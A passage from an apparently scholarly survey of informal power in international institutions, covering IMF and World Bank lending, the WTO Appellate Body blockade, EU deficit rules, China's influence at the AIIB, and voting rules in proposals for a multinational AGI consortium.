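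The evidence on who gets a programme is mixed because the results vary with the measure of political closeness. The evidence on loan size is even weaker. Nelson found that governments with shared beliefs received larger loans, but temporary Council members did not. The major rescues of the 1990s are better evidence of large American favours than any average, because the official histories record who made the calls and what they asked for.

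Showing that the United States acts alone is also harder than showing that politics affects lending. The strongest evidence is that American aid predicted approval in Stone's data while aid from other rich countries did not, and that favours at the World Bank varied with control of Congress. For loan conditions, however, distance from the five main shareholders gave much the same results as distance from the United States on three of the four measures. A clearer test would need more loans on which the United States and the other four openly disagreed, but the board usually decides by consensus, which keeps most such disagreements out of the record.

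## Trade, Europe and rival explanations of informality

Most of the evidence for Stone's theory comes from the IMF and the World Bank, where members' votes depend on their financial contributions and a staff in Washington prepares each decision. If the theory is general, it should also hold at the WTO, where any member can block a decision, and in the European Union, which has no single leading state.

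### Consensus among unequal traders

The WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, in 1995. Both have normally decided by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member objects. A small country has the same right to object as the United States, but *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members are not equally able to sustain a veto. A government whose exporters depend on American customers may not want to be the last one objecting.

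*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) describes two ways of reaching consensus. In law-based bargaining, states stick to the rules, and the result benefits everyone about equally. In power-based bargaining, strong states use leverage from outside the rules, and some members may end up worse off. Steinberg finds that governments opened rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining to close them, when they made the binding rules. He calls this practice "organized hypocrisy" and thinks strong states kept the consensus procedure because it gives them information they can use to set the agenda.

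His main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes a plan, at first called "the power play", that American and European negotiators agreed in 1991. Both sides would withdraw from the 1947 treaty, which obliged them to give every member their most favourable tariffs. They would then sign a new treaty with the same content and extend its benefits only to countries that accepted all the WTO agreements, including several that most developing countries had refused. A country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

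The United States needed a partner for this. According to Steinberg, the US share of GATT members' combined GDP fell from about 65 per cent in GATT's early years to less than 40 per cent by 1973, when the European share had passed 20 per cent.

The threat was structural power in Stone's sense, and it resembles the cases in which Gruber thinks states join an arrangement only because others will go ahead without them. But Stone's account, in which powerful states give up routine influence in exchange for control in emergencies, does not fit this case well. Washington and Brussels changed the rules for everyone rather than asking for an exception, and weaker members had the least say when it mattered most.

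Steinberg thinks the Europeans and the Americans could not repeat the manoeuvre. By 2009 the Europeans had separate trade agreements covering about 40 countries and the Americans had them with 15. These agreements themselves guarantee favourable tariffs, so the partners would keep their market access whatever happened at the WTO. Developing countries have also learned to bundle their demands, which makes it harder to win over any one country with a concession on a single issue.

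Recent events support him. The United States and the EU wanted to permanently extend a 1998 agreement not to tax digital products such as software downloads. The Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the agreement lapsed in March 2026 because members could not reach consensus. By May, 60 of the 166 members had turned to a separate agreement among themselves.

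### A court that was hard to steer

Under the old GATT procedure, a government accused of breaking the rules could block the creation of a panel to hear the complaint, the adoption of the panel's report, or permission for the other side to retaliate. The WTO reversed this rule, so each step now goes ahead unless every member, including the one bringing the complaint, agrees to stop it. Members also created the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, to hear appeals from panels.

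Governments used the new system heavily. Steinberg counts about 12 complaints a year under the GATT (535 in 46 years) and about 34 a year in the WTO's first eight years (269 in total). In cases that began before 2001, 89 per cent of the final reports found that at least one of the disputed measures broke the rules.

As Stone argues, judges are harder to pressure than an executive such as the IMF's management, because they must give legal reasons for their rulings. The automatic steps in WTO dispute settlement also removed the points at which a powerful defendant could bargain.

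The strong states still had some influence. Steinberg reports that the United States and the EC could in practice veto candidates for the Appellate Body. He also describes an American proposal to let the two parties to a case delete passages from a draft ruling if both agreed. A powerful defendant could then have paid the other side to agree. Developing countries blocked the proposal because they wanted to protect the court's independence, even though many of them complained that the court was too activist.

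### The blockade of the Appellate Body

The United States had supported the automatic procedure because it expected to break the rules less often than others. It did not expect the judges to make new law by filling gaps in the agreements, as Steinberg says they did. Because the United States could neither steer the court nor get members to reform it, it stopped the court from working.

Appointing a WTO appeals judge requires consensus, so a single member can block it. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016. Space War's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018), a reprinted AFP report, describes officials under President Trump blocking all new appointments and claiming that rulings favoured developing countries such as China. Each appeal requires three judges, and in December 2019 only one was left. The Biden administration kept blocking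 appointments.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without effect. The Mail & Guardian reports 25 of these appeals "into the void", and four in the past year. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) counts 55 new complaints despite the paralysis. If that figure covers the whole period since 2019, governments have filed about eight complaints a year, a quarter of the early rate. The blockade may not be the only reason for the decline.

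On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO begin choosing new judges. This was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of the court creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

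At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States had imposed them under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against trade practices it judges unfair. Other governments had wanted a stronger WTO procedure partly to challenge such measures. The United States can delay the panel only once, but if it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

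The blockade fits Stone's expectation that a leading state will disengage from rules that hurt it and offer no exceptions. It also supports his treatment of the leading state as a single player better than the American record at UNESCO does, because it has lasted under presidents of both parties. However, the United States used a formal veto that every member has. Its ability to hold out against 132 governments set it apart, and that is closer to Steinberg's argument about consensus.

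The EU, China, Brazil and other members set up a partial replacement in 2020, under which participants send appeals to arbitration. McLoone (2026), in *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, reports that it has 62 participants and covers more than 60 per cent of world trade. It cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

### France, Germany and the Stability and Growth Pact

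The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP. Germany proposed it in 1995 to stop other countries from borrowing too much once they shared its currency, and the members adopted it in 1997, according to *Ruling Europe* (Heipertz and Verdun, 2010). A country that stays above the limit goes through a series of steps that can end in fines.

By 2003 both France and Germany were above the deficit limit, and the European Commission wanted to move them a step closer to fines. *The politics of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2010) recounts how the EU's finance ministers effectively suspended the pact on 25 November instead. Graham (2003), in the Financial Times, attributed the decision to France and Germany, which had swayed a majority of the other governments. The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which partly annulled their decision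 in 2004. The governments rewrote the pact in 2005.

In Stone's theory this is an override. The two largest euro economies would have suffered from obeying the rule, so the other governments made an exception for them. The Court could defend the procedure but could not make the ministers punish anyone. A year later, the powerful states had a more flexible rule.

Portugal's treatment offers only limited support for this reading. Portugal had broken the limit earlier, and in 2002 the ministers opened the procedure against it. Its government cut spending and brought the deficit back under 3 per cent, partly with one-off measures. Because Portugal complied, it never reached the stage at which the ministers spared France and Germany, and they might have spared it too.

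### Exceptions for governments in trouble at home

Kleine (*Informal governance in the European Union*, 2013) agrees with Stone that practice in the EU often departs from the formal rules, but explains it differently. According to Stone's summary of her work, governments avoid pushing another government too far when an issue threatens its political support at home, and each expects the same consideration when it is in trouble. Kleine finds no evidence that a country's material power affects how much consideration it gets.

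Such a practice invites false claims, since any government can say that a law would be politically disastrous. Kleine's article *Knowing your limits* adds that an unwritten understanding is necessarily vague, so members will quarrel over when it applies, which can damage the organization's legitimacy. Her solution is the presidency of the EU Council, where governments negotiate laws. A different country chairs the Council every six months. The others can trust a chair with no stake in an issue to judge whether a claim is genuine. If the chair wants an exception for itself, it leaves the matter to the next presidency.

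A neutral chair that can identify genuine claims for an exception keeps governments granting them, provided the governments believe the chair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other governments lose 3 units whenever they grant an exception. If they refuse a genuine claim they lose 10, because the government concerned stops cooperating, and if they refuse a false one they lose nothing. When they can't tell claims apart and 40 per cent are genuine, refusing would lose them 4 on average, so they grant every claim, which encourages more false ones. Once fewer than 30 per cent are genuine, they do better by refusing every claim, including the genuine ones.

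Stone replies that Kleine studied routine legislation, where most governments had little at stake. He suggests she might have found more evidence of power in the euro crisis, when Germany's critical interests were involved. The IMF's exemption for Greece in 2010, which followed a decision among European governments, shows how much those governments could settle informally.

Even there, the explanation is disputed. In *Explaining Informal Policy-Making Patterns in the Eurozone Crisis*, Schoeller, Guidi and Karagiannis consider two explanations for the partnership between the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy. One is that Germany used the partnership to get the policies it wanted. The other is that both countries relied on it to avoid unfavourable treatment by EU institutions, because no treaty can settle every question in advance.

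The suspension of the pact does not fit Kleine's mechanism well. Italy, which held the presidency in November 2003, had heavy debts and a deficit near the limit, so it had its own reasons to want lenient enforcement. On Kleine's account, Italy should have left the decision to Ireland, which took over in January. Instead, the ministers decided while Italy was still in the chair. This is only one case, and it concerns enforcement rather than legislation.

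### Informal bodies and informality among equals

States can also avoid formal rules by never writing them. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) examine groups of states, such as the G-20, that meet regularly for a shared purpose but have neither a binding agreement nor an independent secretariat. They argue that states choose such bodies when they want to act fast, keep their commitments vague or be free to change course. Informal meetings also let governments find out, at low risk, what others want before a formal organization acts. However, a body without staff struggles with complicated work.

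Vabulas and Snidal develop this efficiency-based explanation mainly for states of similar power. Stone addresses a different question, why states depart from the rules of formal organizations. Both explanations apply to the G-7. Stone argues that the United States used the G-7's confidential meetings to steer the IMF, and that most of the Fund's major policy changes were announced there first. Even after the G-20 became more prominent, G-7 deputy finance ministers held conference calls before important loans. The need for speed explains why a few officials confer beforehand, but not why they come from these seven countries. The money those countries provide may be part of the reason. Weak states also form informal groups, for instance to strengthen their bargaining position in trade talks.

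Verdier objects that the efficiency argument leaves out cheating. Governments accept the delays and expense of a treaty partly because it deters cheating, so without a treaty they need some other protection. One option is to cooperate only with governments that share their aims, but it is hard to know which ones do. Ratifying a treaty takes effort, so it reveals much more about how serious a government is than an informal promise, which takes almost none.

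Stone's theory avoids this difficulty because a superpower gets its way through its outside option. Verdier objects that this theory does not cover countries of comparable power. In his own model, each of these countries has an outside option because it can find other partners. A government that encounters a cheater can switch partners, so it does not need to know in advance whom to trust.

Suppose, in another invented example, that two countries each gain 5 a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it gains 6 that year and its partner loses 3. The partner loses 3 every year if it cannot leave, but only once if it can. If the cheat then spends a year finding a new partner and gains nothing that year, it ends up with 6 over two years instead of 10. If cheating brought in 12, the cheat would gain more than by cooperating, which is why informal cooperation in Verdier's model works only when the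 temptation is mild. In this example, cooperation would also fail if the cheat could find a new victim at once.

Outside options therefore have opposite effects in the two theories. In Stone's, one state has a much better option than the rest and can escape the rules, whereas in Verdier's every state has an option, which protects them from each other. Verdier finds that governments used informal security agreements more freely when alliances were loose, as in the decades after 1815 and after the Cold War, than when great powers were locked into rival blocs. The period after the Cold War fits Stone's theory equally well, because American power was then at its height, but the years after 1815 fit Verdier's better, because several great powers shared control of European affairs.

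### Telling power from efficiency

Stone and Kleine both expect a powerful government with serious trouble at home to get an exception, so the case of France and Germany cannot decide between them. They disagree about other combinations, at least when the stakes are high:

| Government asking for an exception | Kleine's account | Stone's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with serious trouble at home | Gets the exception | Usually has to follow the rules |
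| Powerful, with a strong interest but little trouble at home | Has to follow the rules | Gets the exception |

Researchers could best distinguish power from efficiency by studying what happens when a powerful state asks for an exception after a neutral chair has judged its domestic case to be weak. Efficiency is the better explanation if the other states refuse and the powerful state complies, while power is the better explanation if they give way. Researchers would need to compare requests with similar stakes, because Stone concedes that power may matter little in routine business. They would also need records of failed requests, but even these would be incomplete evidence because a small government that expects a refusal may never ask.

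## How China gains influence in multilateral institutions

The People's Republic of China took over China's seat at the IMF and the World Bank in 1980, after both had worked under American leadership for more than thirty years. It has since helped found several other organizations. In *China and the Global Economic Order*, Chin and Gallagher (2025) argue that China simultaneously follows the older institutions' rules, "shakes" them from inside, and makes new rules outside.

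### Taking, shaking and making rules

For its first two decades as an IMF member, China was mainly a *rule-taker*. IMF staff taught its central bank to compile balance-of-payments statistics to the Fund's standards, and in 1996 China made its currency freely convertible for trade, as the Fund's rules require. It borrowed from the Fund only in the 1980s and repaid early.

China became a *rule-maker* after watching how the IMF and the United States handled the Asian crisis of 1997. It helped create the Chiang Mai swap network in 2000 and later the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). It also helped create the New Development Bank and a $100 billion reserve pool with the other BRICS countries, originally Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Its central bank offers swap lines as well. As a *rule-shaker*, China pressed the IMF to give developing countries larger quotas and to tolerate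 more capital controls. In 2016 it got the renminbi added to the currencies that set the value of the IMF's special drawing rights.

Chin and Gallagher use the term "two-way countervailing power" for China's strategy of working within existing institutions while also creating new ones. Membership in the existing institutions gives China a place to press for change and officials who know how such institutions work. The new institutions give it an alternative, so other members of the existing ones have a reason to offer concessions to keep it. Earlier scholars mostly thought China created new institutions to gain influence in the existing ones. Chin and Gallagher think it is also preparing for the possibility of leaving them.

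This is the logic of Stone's outside option, used by a challenger, but the timing supports only part of it. IMF members agreed to raise China's quota in 2010, several years before the AIIB or the BRICS pool existed, so neither can have produced that concession. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that many observers see China's frustration over its votes as one reason it created the AIIB. If they are right, slow reform of the existing institutions helped lead China to build a new one.

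In *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, Wang and Sampson (2022) distinguish *inside measures*, such as complaining or voting against proposals, from *outside measures*, such as using a different bank or founding one. They think the order of these measures affects whether they work, and that China did best when it used its leverage inside an institution first. China had more success in changing policy, toward more infrastructure lending and less interference in borrowers' affairs, than in gaining votes.

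The order of the steps may not be the cause. Wang and Sampson point out that voting shares are zero-sum, because one member can gain share only if another loses it. China took few decisive steps inside the banks on voting shares, perhaps because it expected to fail. The difficulty of the issue could then explain both the missing first step and the poor result.

### Votes, money, posts and partners

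China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its share of IMF votes is about a third of that, and no other member has so large a gap between the two. *Mapping China's Participation in Multilateral Development Institutions and Funds* (Morris, Rockafellow and Rose, 2021) compiles China's voting shares at the development banks. The table adds later figures for the two new banks.

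| Bank | Earlier share of votes | Later share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank (main lending arm) | 2.8% (2010) | 5.1% (2021) |
| Asian Development Bank | 6.2% (2010) | 5.4% (2019) |
| African Development Bank | 1.1% (2010) | 1.4% (2021) |
| New Development Bank | 20% (2017) | 19% (2025) |
| AIIB | 26.1% (2016) | 26.4% (2026) |

China can give money to multilateral institutions even where it cannot easily buy more votes. Morris and colleagues find that China's discretionary contributions to multilateral development bodies more than quadrupled between 2010–12 and 2019–21. China set up a $2 billion fund at each of the African and Inter-American development banks, although it has almost no votes at the latter. It has also committed about $63 billion to the IMF beyond its quota, but this extra money gives it no additional votes.

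It is harder to show how much influence China has gained from its financial contributions. China provided 3.84 per cent of the 2021 contributions to the World Bank's fund for its poorest borrowers, up from 0.10 per cent in 2007. The United States and other large donors once changed that fund's lending rules by attaching conditions to their contributions, but a threat by China to withhold money would be much weaker because its share is so small. China also ranked only 22nd in voluntary contributions to the UN's development agencies in 2019.

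China has gained senior posts more quickly than votes. The IMF created an additional deputy managing director post in 2011, and a Chinese citizen has held it since. Since 2024, another Chinese citizen has been a managing director of the World Bank, in charge of administration. By custom, Americans still hold the World Bank's presidency and the second-highest post at the IMF. But in June 2026 the United States had no Senate-confirmed representative at either institution, and Treasury civil servants were filling in.

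China also works through coalitions. In 2009 it backed an Indonesian proposal to send some of the G-20's crisis money through the Asian Development Bank instead of the IMF, and the bank then created a new facility worth up to $3 billion. But China makes concessions to its coalition partners. It supplied $41 billion of the BRICS pool but agreed to draw no more than $21 billion. In the Chiang Mai arrangement, whose members now pool their commitments, AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) lists China and Hong Kong together as holding 28.41 per cent of the votes, the same share as Japan and as the ten South-East Asian members combined.

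### The Doing Business inquiry

China has also been accused of pressuring the staff of institutions it does not lead. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Chinese officials pushed Taiwanese employees of the World Bank to obtain Chinese passports and blocked a Bank report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies. The best-documented case concerns *Doing Business*, the Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company.

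Chinese officials had complained that the World Bank's Doing Business ranking ignored their reforms. In 2017, a late draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Staff then changed some of the Chinese data, and the Bank published the report with China in 78th place.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported to the Bank's board in September 2021. It concluded that aides to the Bank's president had put direct and indirect pressure on the team behind the ranking, and that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed the team to make specific changes to China's data. During the period when the pressure was applied, the Bank was seeking support from its members, including China, for a capital increase.

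Georgieva, who had become the IMF's managing director in 2019, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter itself and found in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and it expressed full confidence in her. The World Bank had already abandoned the ranking.

According to WilmerHale, the pressure on the team came mainly from the Bank's own managers, who knew what Beijing wanted and needed its support. That resembles the model by Malis and colleagues, but in their model a member's influence comes from its votes, and China had fewer than 5 per cent of the Bank's. China's value as a source of capital seems to have mattered more. The favour was small, though, and concerned a ranking rather than a loan. The case also shows how much such a favour can harm an institution once outsiders learn of it.

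### Does China have a veto at the AIIB?

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing in January 2016 to finance infrastructure, mostly in Asia. The United States lobbied its allies to stay out, but many of them joined. The bank now has 110 members, not including the United States and Japan.

Sources disagree on whether China has a formal veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. *China-Based Multilateral Development Banks and Their Role in Global Development Finance* (Srinivas and Bedford, 2025) states in its summary that China has no unilateral veto, but later describes a "de facto veto" over major decisions. *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu, 2026) states that China has a formal veto. The answer is in the bank's charter, the *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (UK Foreign and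 Commonwealth Office, 2015).

| Decision | Majority required | Can China (26.4%) block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | Majority of votes cast | No |
| Admitting a member | Majority of governors, with a majority of all votes | No |
| Setting major policies, or delegating powers to the president | 75% of all votes | Yes |
| Electing or removing the president, raising capital, amending the charter | Two-thirds of governors, with 75% of all votes | Yes |

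China can block any decision that needs 75 per cent of the votes, because the other members have only 73.6 per cent, which is 1.4 points too few. No clause gives China this veto by name. Almost the same margin protects the American veto at the IMF. China cannot pass such a decision alone, and it cannot stop a loan that most of the votes support.

*China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Set For Membership Expansion* (The Diplomat, 2017) relayed a report that China might be willing to give up its veto as new members joined. Jin Liqun, the bank's first president, also said that China's share would fall. Membership has almost doubled, but China's share has hardly changed, partly because of the voting rules.

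China would keep its veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank even if other countries bought every remaining share. Each share carries one vote, each of the 57 founding members gets 600 more (34,200 in all), and all members split another 12 per cent of the total equally. The charter authorized one million shares. By 2021 members had taken about 970,000, of which China held about 298,000. If other countries bought the rest, the total would be (1,000,000 + 34,200) / 0.88, or about 1,175,000 votes, and China would have about 299,700 of them, or 25.5 per cent. Its share could fall below the 25 per cent needed for a veto only by its own choice or through changes it can veto, such as a capital increase.

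China gave up some votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It holds 30.7 per cent of the shares and 26.5 per cent of the votes in the figures that Srinivas and Bedford use, a gap of about four points. The American gap at the World Bank is less than one point. Stone's theory predicts concessions like China's, though here too the extra votes go mainly to the smallest shareholders.

### The president and the party

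The AIIB's president has the kind of wide discretion that, in Stone's account, makes interference easiest. The bank's directors do not live at its headquarters, whereas the IMF's directors work in the same building as its staff. The AIIB's president also has delegated power to approve some projects (AIIB, 2026). Delegating that power requires 75 per cent of the votes, and China had enough votes to block it.

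China can also block any candidate for president. The charter requires an "open, transparent and merit-based process" and a president from the Asia-Pacific region. Both presidents so far had been Chinese vice ministers of finance and had represented China on the World Bank's board. Jin served two five-year terms, and Zou Jiayi succeeded him on 16 January 2026. Zhu writes that Zou has deeper ties to the Communist Party than Jin, because she held senior positions in its anti-corruption arm and in China's political advisory body. Zou has promised continuity. Her career makes it easier for the party to reach her informally, but it is not evidence that the party directs the bank's decisions.

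Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's global communications, made that claim when he resigned in June 2023, saying that party members operated "like an invisible government inside the bank". The Chinese embassy in Canada called his claims "outright lies". The bank's internal review "found no evidence of undue or improper influence" on its decisions, and the bank pointed to the clauses in its charter against political considerations. Canada suspended its participation, and the Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the suspension was indefinite.

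Neither side's evidence is strong. Pickard worked in communications, so he may have seen how officials behaved at headquarters without seeing how they chose projects. The bank investigated itself. Its charter also proves little, because the IMF's Articles likewise forbid members to influence the staff. An outside inquiry with access to internal messages, like the one at the World Bank, would be more convincing than either side's evidence.

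### Who receives the loans

China does not appear to use AIIB loans to reward its friends. *Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim, 2026) found that voting with China at the UN, trading with it and belonging to its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure, made no detectable difference to a country's chance of receiving an AIIB project in a given year. The study used data on 354 projects, and its main sample covers 62 members, excluding China and high-income countries. The largest recipient is India, which opposes the Belt and Road.

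Borrowing from the World Bank in the previous year was the best predictor of whether a country got an AIIB project. Huikuri and Shim estimate that about 2.7 times as much World Bank financing (a rise of one unit in its logarithm) raises the chance of a project by 11 per cent. Countries with a seat on the World Bank's board were also more likely to get an AIIB project. The AIIB tended to send World Bank borrowers project leaders who had worked at Western-led institutions.

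Huikuri and Shim conclude that the AIIB is poaching the World Bank's most important clients to extend China's influence. They consider two other explanations: that the same countries simply ask both banks for money, and that the AIIB copies the World Bank's choices because they look safe. Their evidence against the second is that the AIIB also followed the World Bank's lending for projects other than infrastructure, from which it should learn little about infrastructure risks. And it followed the World Bank only in lending to governments, not in lending to private companies.

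But joint projects could produce much of this pattern. Zhu reports that other development banks lead and co-finance over a third of the AIIB's portfolio. The AIIB is young and has 700 staff, compared with the World Bank's 20,000, so it has good reason to work where a partner has already done the groundwork, and to send people who know that partner's procedures. The main estimates also compare different countries instead of following each one over time, so a lasting difference between countries, such as a government's skill in preparing projects, could explain part of the result. The evidence that China's friends receive no favours is therefore stronger than the evidence for the motive.

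### Established norms or control from Beijing

Srinivas and Bedford compare the AIIB with three other banks, including the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and argue that it is a genuine multilateral bank with similar governance. It lends almost entirely in dollars and has the highest credit rating. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bank put all proposed projects in Russia and Belarus on hold, although Russia is a founding member with about 6 per cent of the votes. Zhu argues that the bank depends too much on its partners to serve as an instrument of Chinese policy.

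The bank's decisions alone cannot rule out Chinese control. According to Huikuri and Shim, the board has approved every proposal unanimously. As at the IMF, any influence would come earlier, when staff screen ideas and draft agreements. The freeze on Russian projects may also have served China's interests, since China would lose a lot if investors or Western members abandoned the bank.

A bank that follows established norms can thus be useful to China even if China doesn't direct its decisions. China's formal power would matter most if those norms conflicted with one of its important interests. Stone's theory predicts that China would then seek an exception, but there is no well-documented case of such an exception at the AIIB. The record so far is equally consistent with China holding back in ordinary times and with the bank not yet having affected China's important interests.

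### Which American methods China has

At the AIIB, China has reproduced much of the American position at the IMF and the World Bank. It holds slightly more than the share of votes needed to block major changes, the headquarters are in its capital, and one of its citizens heads the staff. In the older institutions, it has copied the American use of money and senior posts to gain influence. The Doing Business case suggests that managers there sometimes try to please China, as they do the United States.

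China has no way to shape an IMF loan before the board sees it. It also has less reliable partners than the United States, which can usually count on the other G-7 countries. India has the same voting share as China at the New Development Bank, and Japan has the same share as China in the Chiang Mai arrangement. China does not issue the currency that countries in crisis most often need. Chinese citizens are also less prominent among the AIIB's project leaders than Americans are among the World Bank's staff. 15 per cent of AIIB projects have had a Chinese leader, while 21 per cent have had an Indian one.

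China, however, has an advantage over the United States in lending outside these institutions. Chin and Gallagher calculate that from 2008 to 2022, China's two state policy banks lent developing countries about as much as the World Bank did. China also has about $3.5 trillion in foreign reserves, many times what the US Treasury's emergency fund can lend. China therefore has strong outside options but little informal power inside the IMF. Stone's theory predicts that other members will give such a state more influence, but the United States can veto an increase in China's IMF quota.

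## Formal control in proposals for a multinational AGI consortium

At the IMF and the AIIB, the largest member has a minority of the votes, just large enough for a veto. The most detailed plan for a multinational AGI consortium would give the United States a majority of the votes. Two of the other main proposals contain no voting rule.

### One permitted developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international facility with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from using more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. They would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computation their customers use.

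The United States and China could champion the project together, perhaps basing it at a neutral site such as Singapore. Every country could join the ban and share in the benefits, but only a small, vetted group would do the most advanced research.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, and their proposal has no voting rule, veto or exit clause. As a penalty, members would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty and members that broke it. A country that left would presumably face the same controls. Only states that make chips or chipmaking equipment could apply this penalty, so they would have power over the rest however the members divided the votes.

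MAGIC could also grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries. Later members would then be in the position Gruber describes, joining because others have already gone ahead.

### Why Intelsat became the model

Earlier writers had compared a joint AGI project to the physics laboratory CERN or to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2025, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The paper argues that the satellite consortium Intelsat is a useful precedent because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

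The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone. It chose a joint project largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, but also because it needed other countries to accept ground stations.

Each member's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on its use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent.

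Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. But if the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States could then pass these decisions with their support and no European votes. It had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

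COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system and contracted out the technical work. The US president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the US used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979.

The United States had expected to lose influence in 1973. It cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and promised to renegotiate later in return for control at the start. This is roughly the opposite of Ikenberry's bargain, in which the leading state gives up early gains to secure a lasting advantage.

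The precedent is weaker in other respects. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they had little bargaining power. In AI, the United States depends on allies and partners for essential equipment, which gives them more bargaining power. AGI would also matter more to the military than communications satellites did, and private companies own nearly all the chips. Forethought still thinks the model is feasible if membership is limited.

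### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip industry, because leaving it out would make it easier for China to join later.

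The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the MAGIC threshold.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members, would receive 10 per cent. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would not vote.

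With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone and block any decision. Major decisions, such as which company does the work, what values the AI follows, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for these, or about 31 per cent of the votes that other members hold. It needed almost the same proportion for important decisions when Intelsat began (12.5 out of 39.9).

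The main proposal adds a second requirement for major decisions, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could block such a decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement. Without it, the eight allied founders could not stop a major decision even if they all voted against it, because they have only 15 per cent of the votes and the United States could get the support it needed from other countries.

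The treaty is also unclear about how to count votes. If companies bought all the equity on sale and only government-held shares counted towards the total, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then make major decisions alone too.

The plan backs up its voting rules with physical controls. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Each founder would count equally in that decision, so the United States would have no veto.

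Non-members in good standing would get a share of the profits, limited access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. The draft has no exit clause, but a member that left would presumably be treated in one of these two ways. Which countries are in good standing is a major decision, so the United States could block any change in a country's status. This would give it some formal control over how attractive it was for other members to leave.

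In one respect the plan reverses the bargain Stone describes, in which a powerful state trades routine votes for control in emergencies. The United States would run routine business but share control over the matters it would probably care about most, such as deployment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this division as a way to make the project acceptable to the United States and avoid bureaucracy. Stone's theory suggests that the United States would find shared control over those matters the hardest limit to respect.

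Forethought calls the work tentative and does not currently plan to take most of it further.

### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a project that excludes both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. According to the memo, these countries must otherwise choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind.

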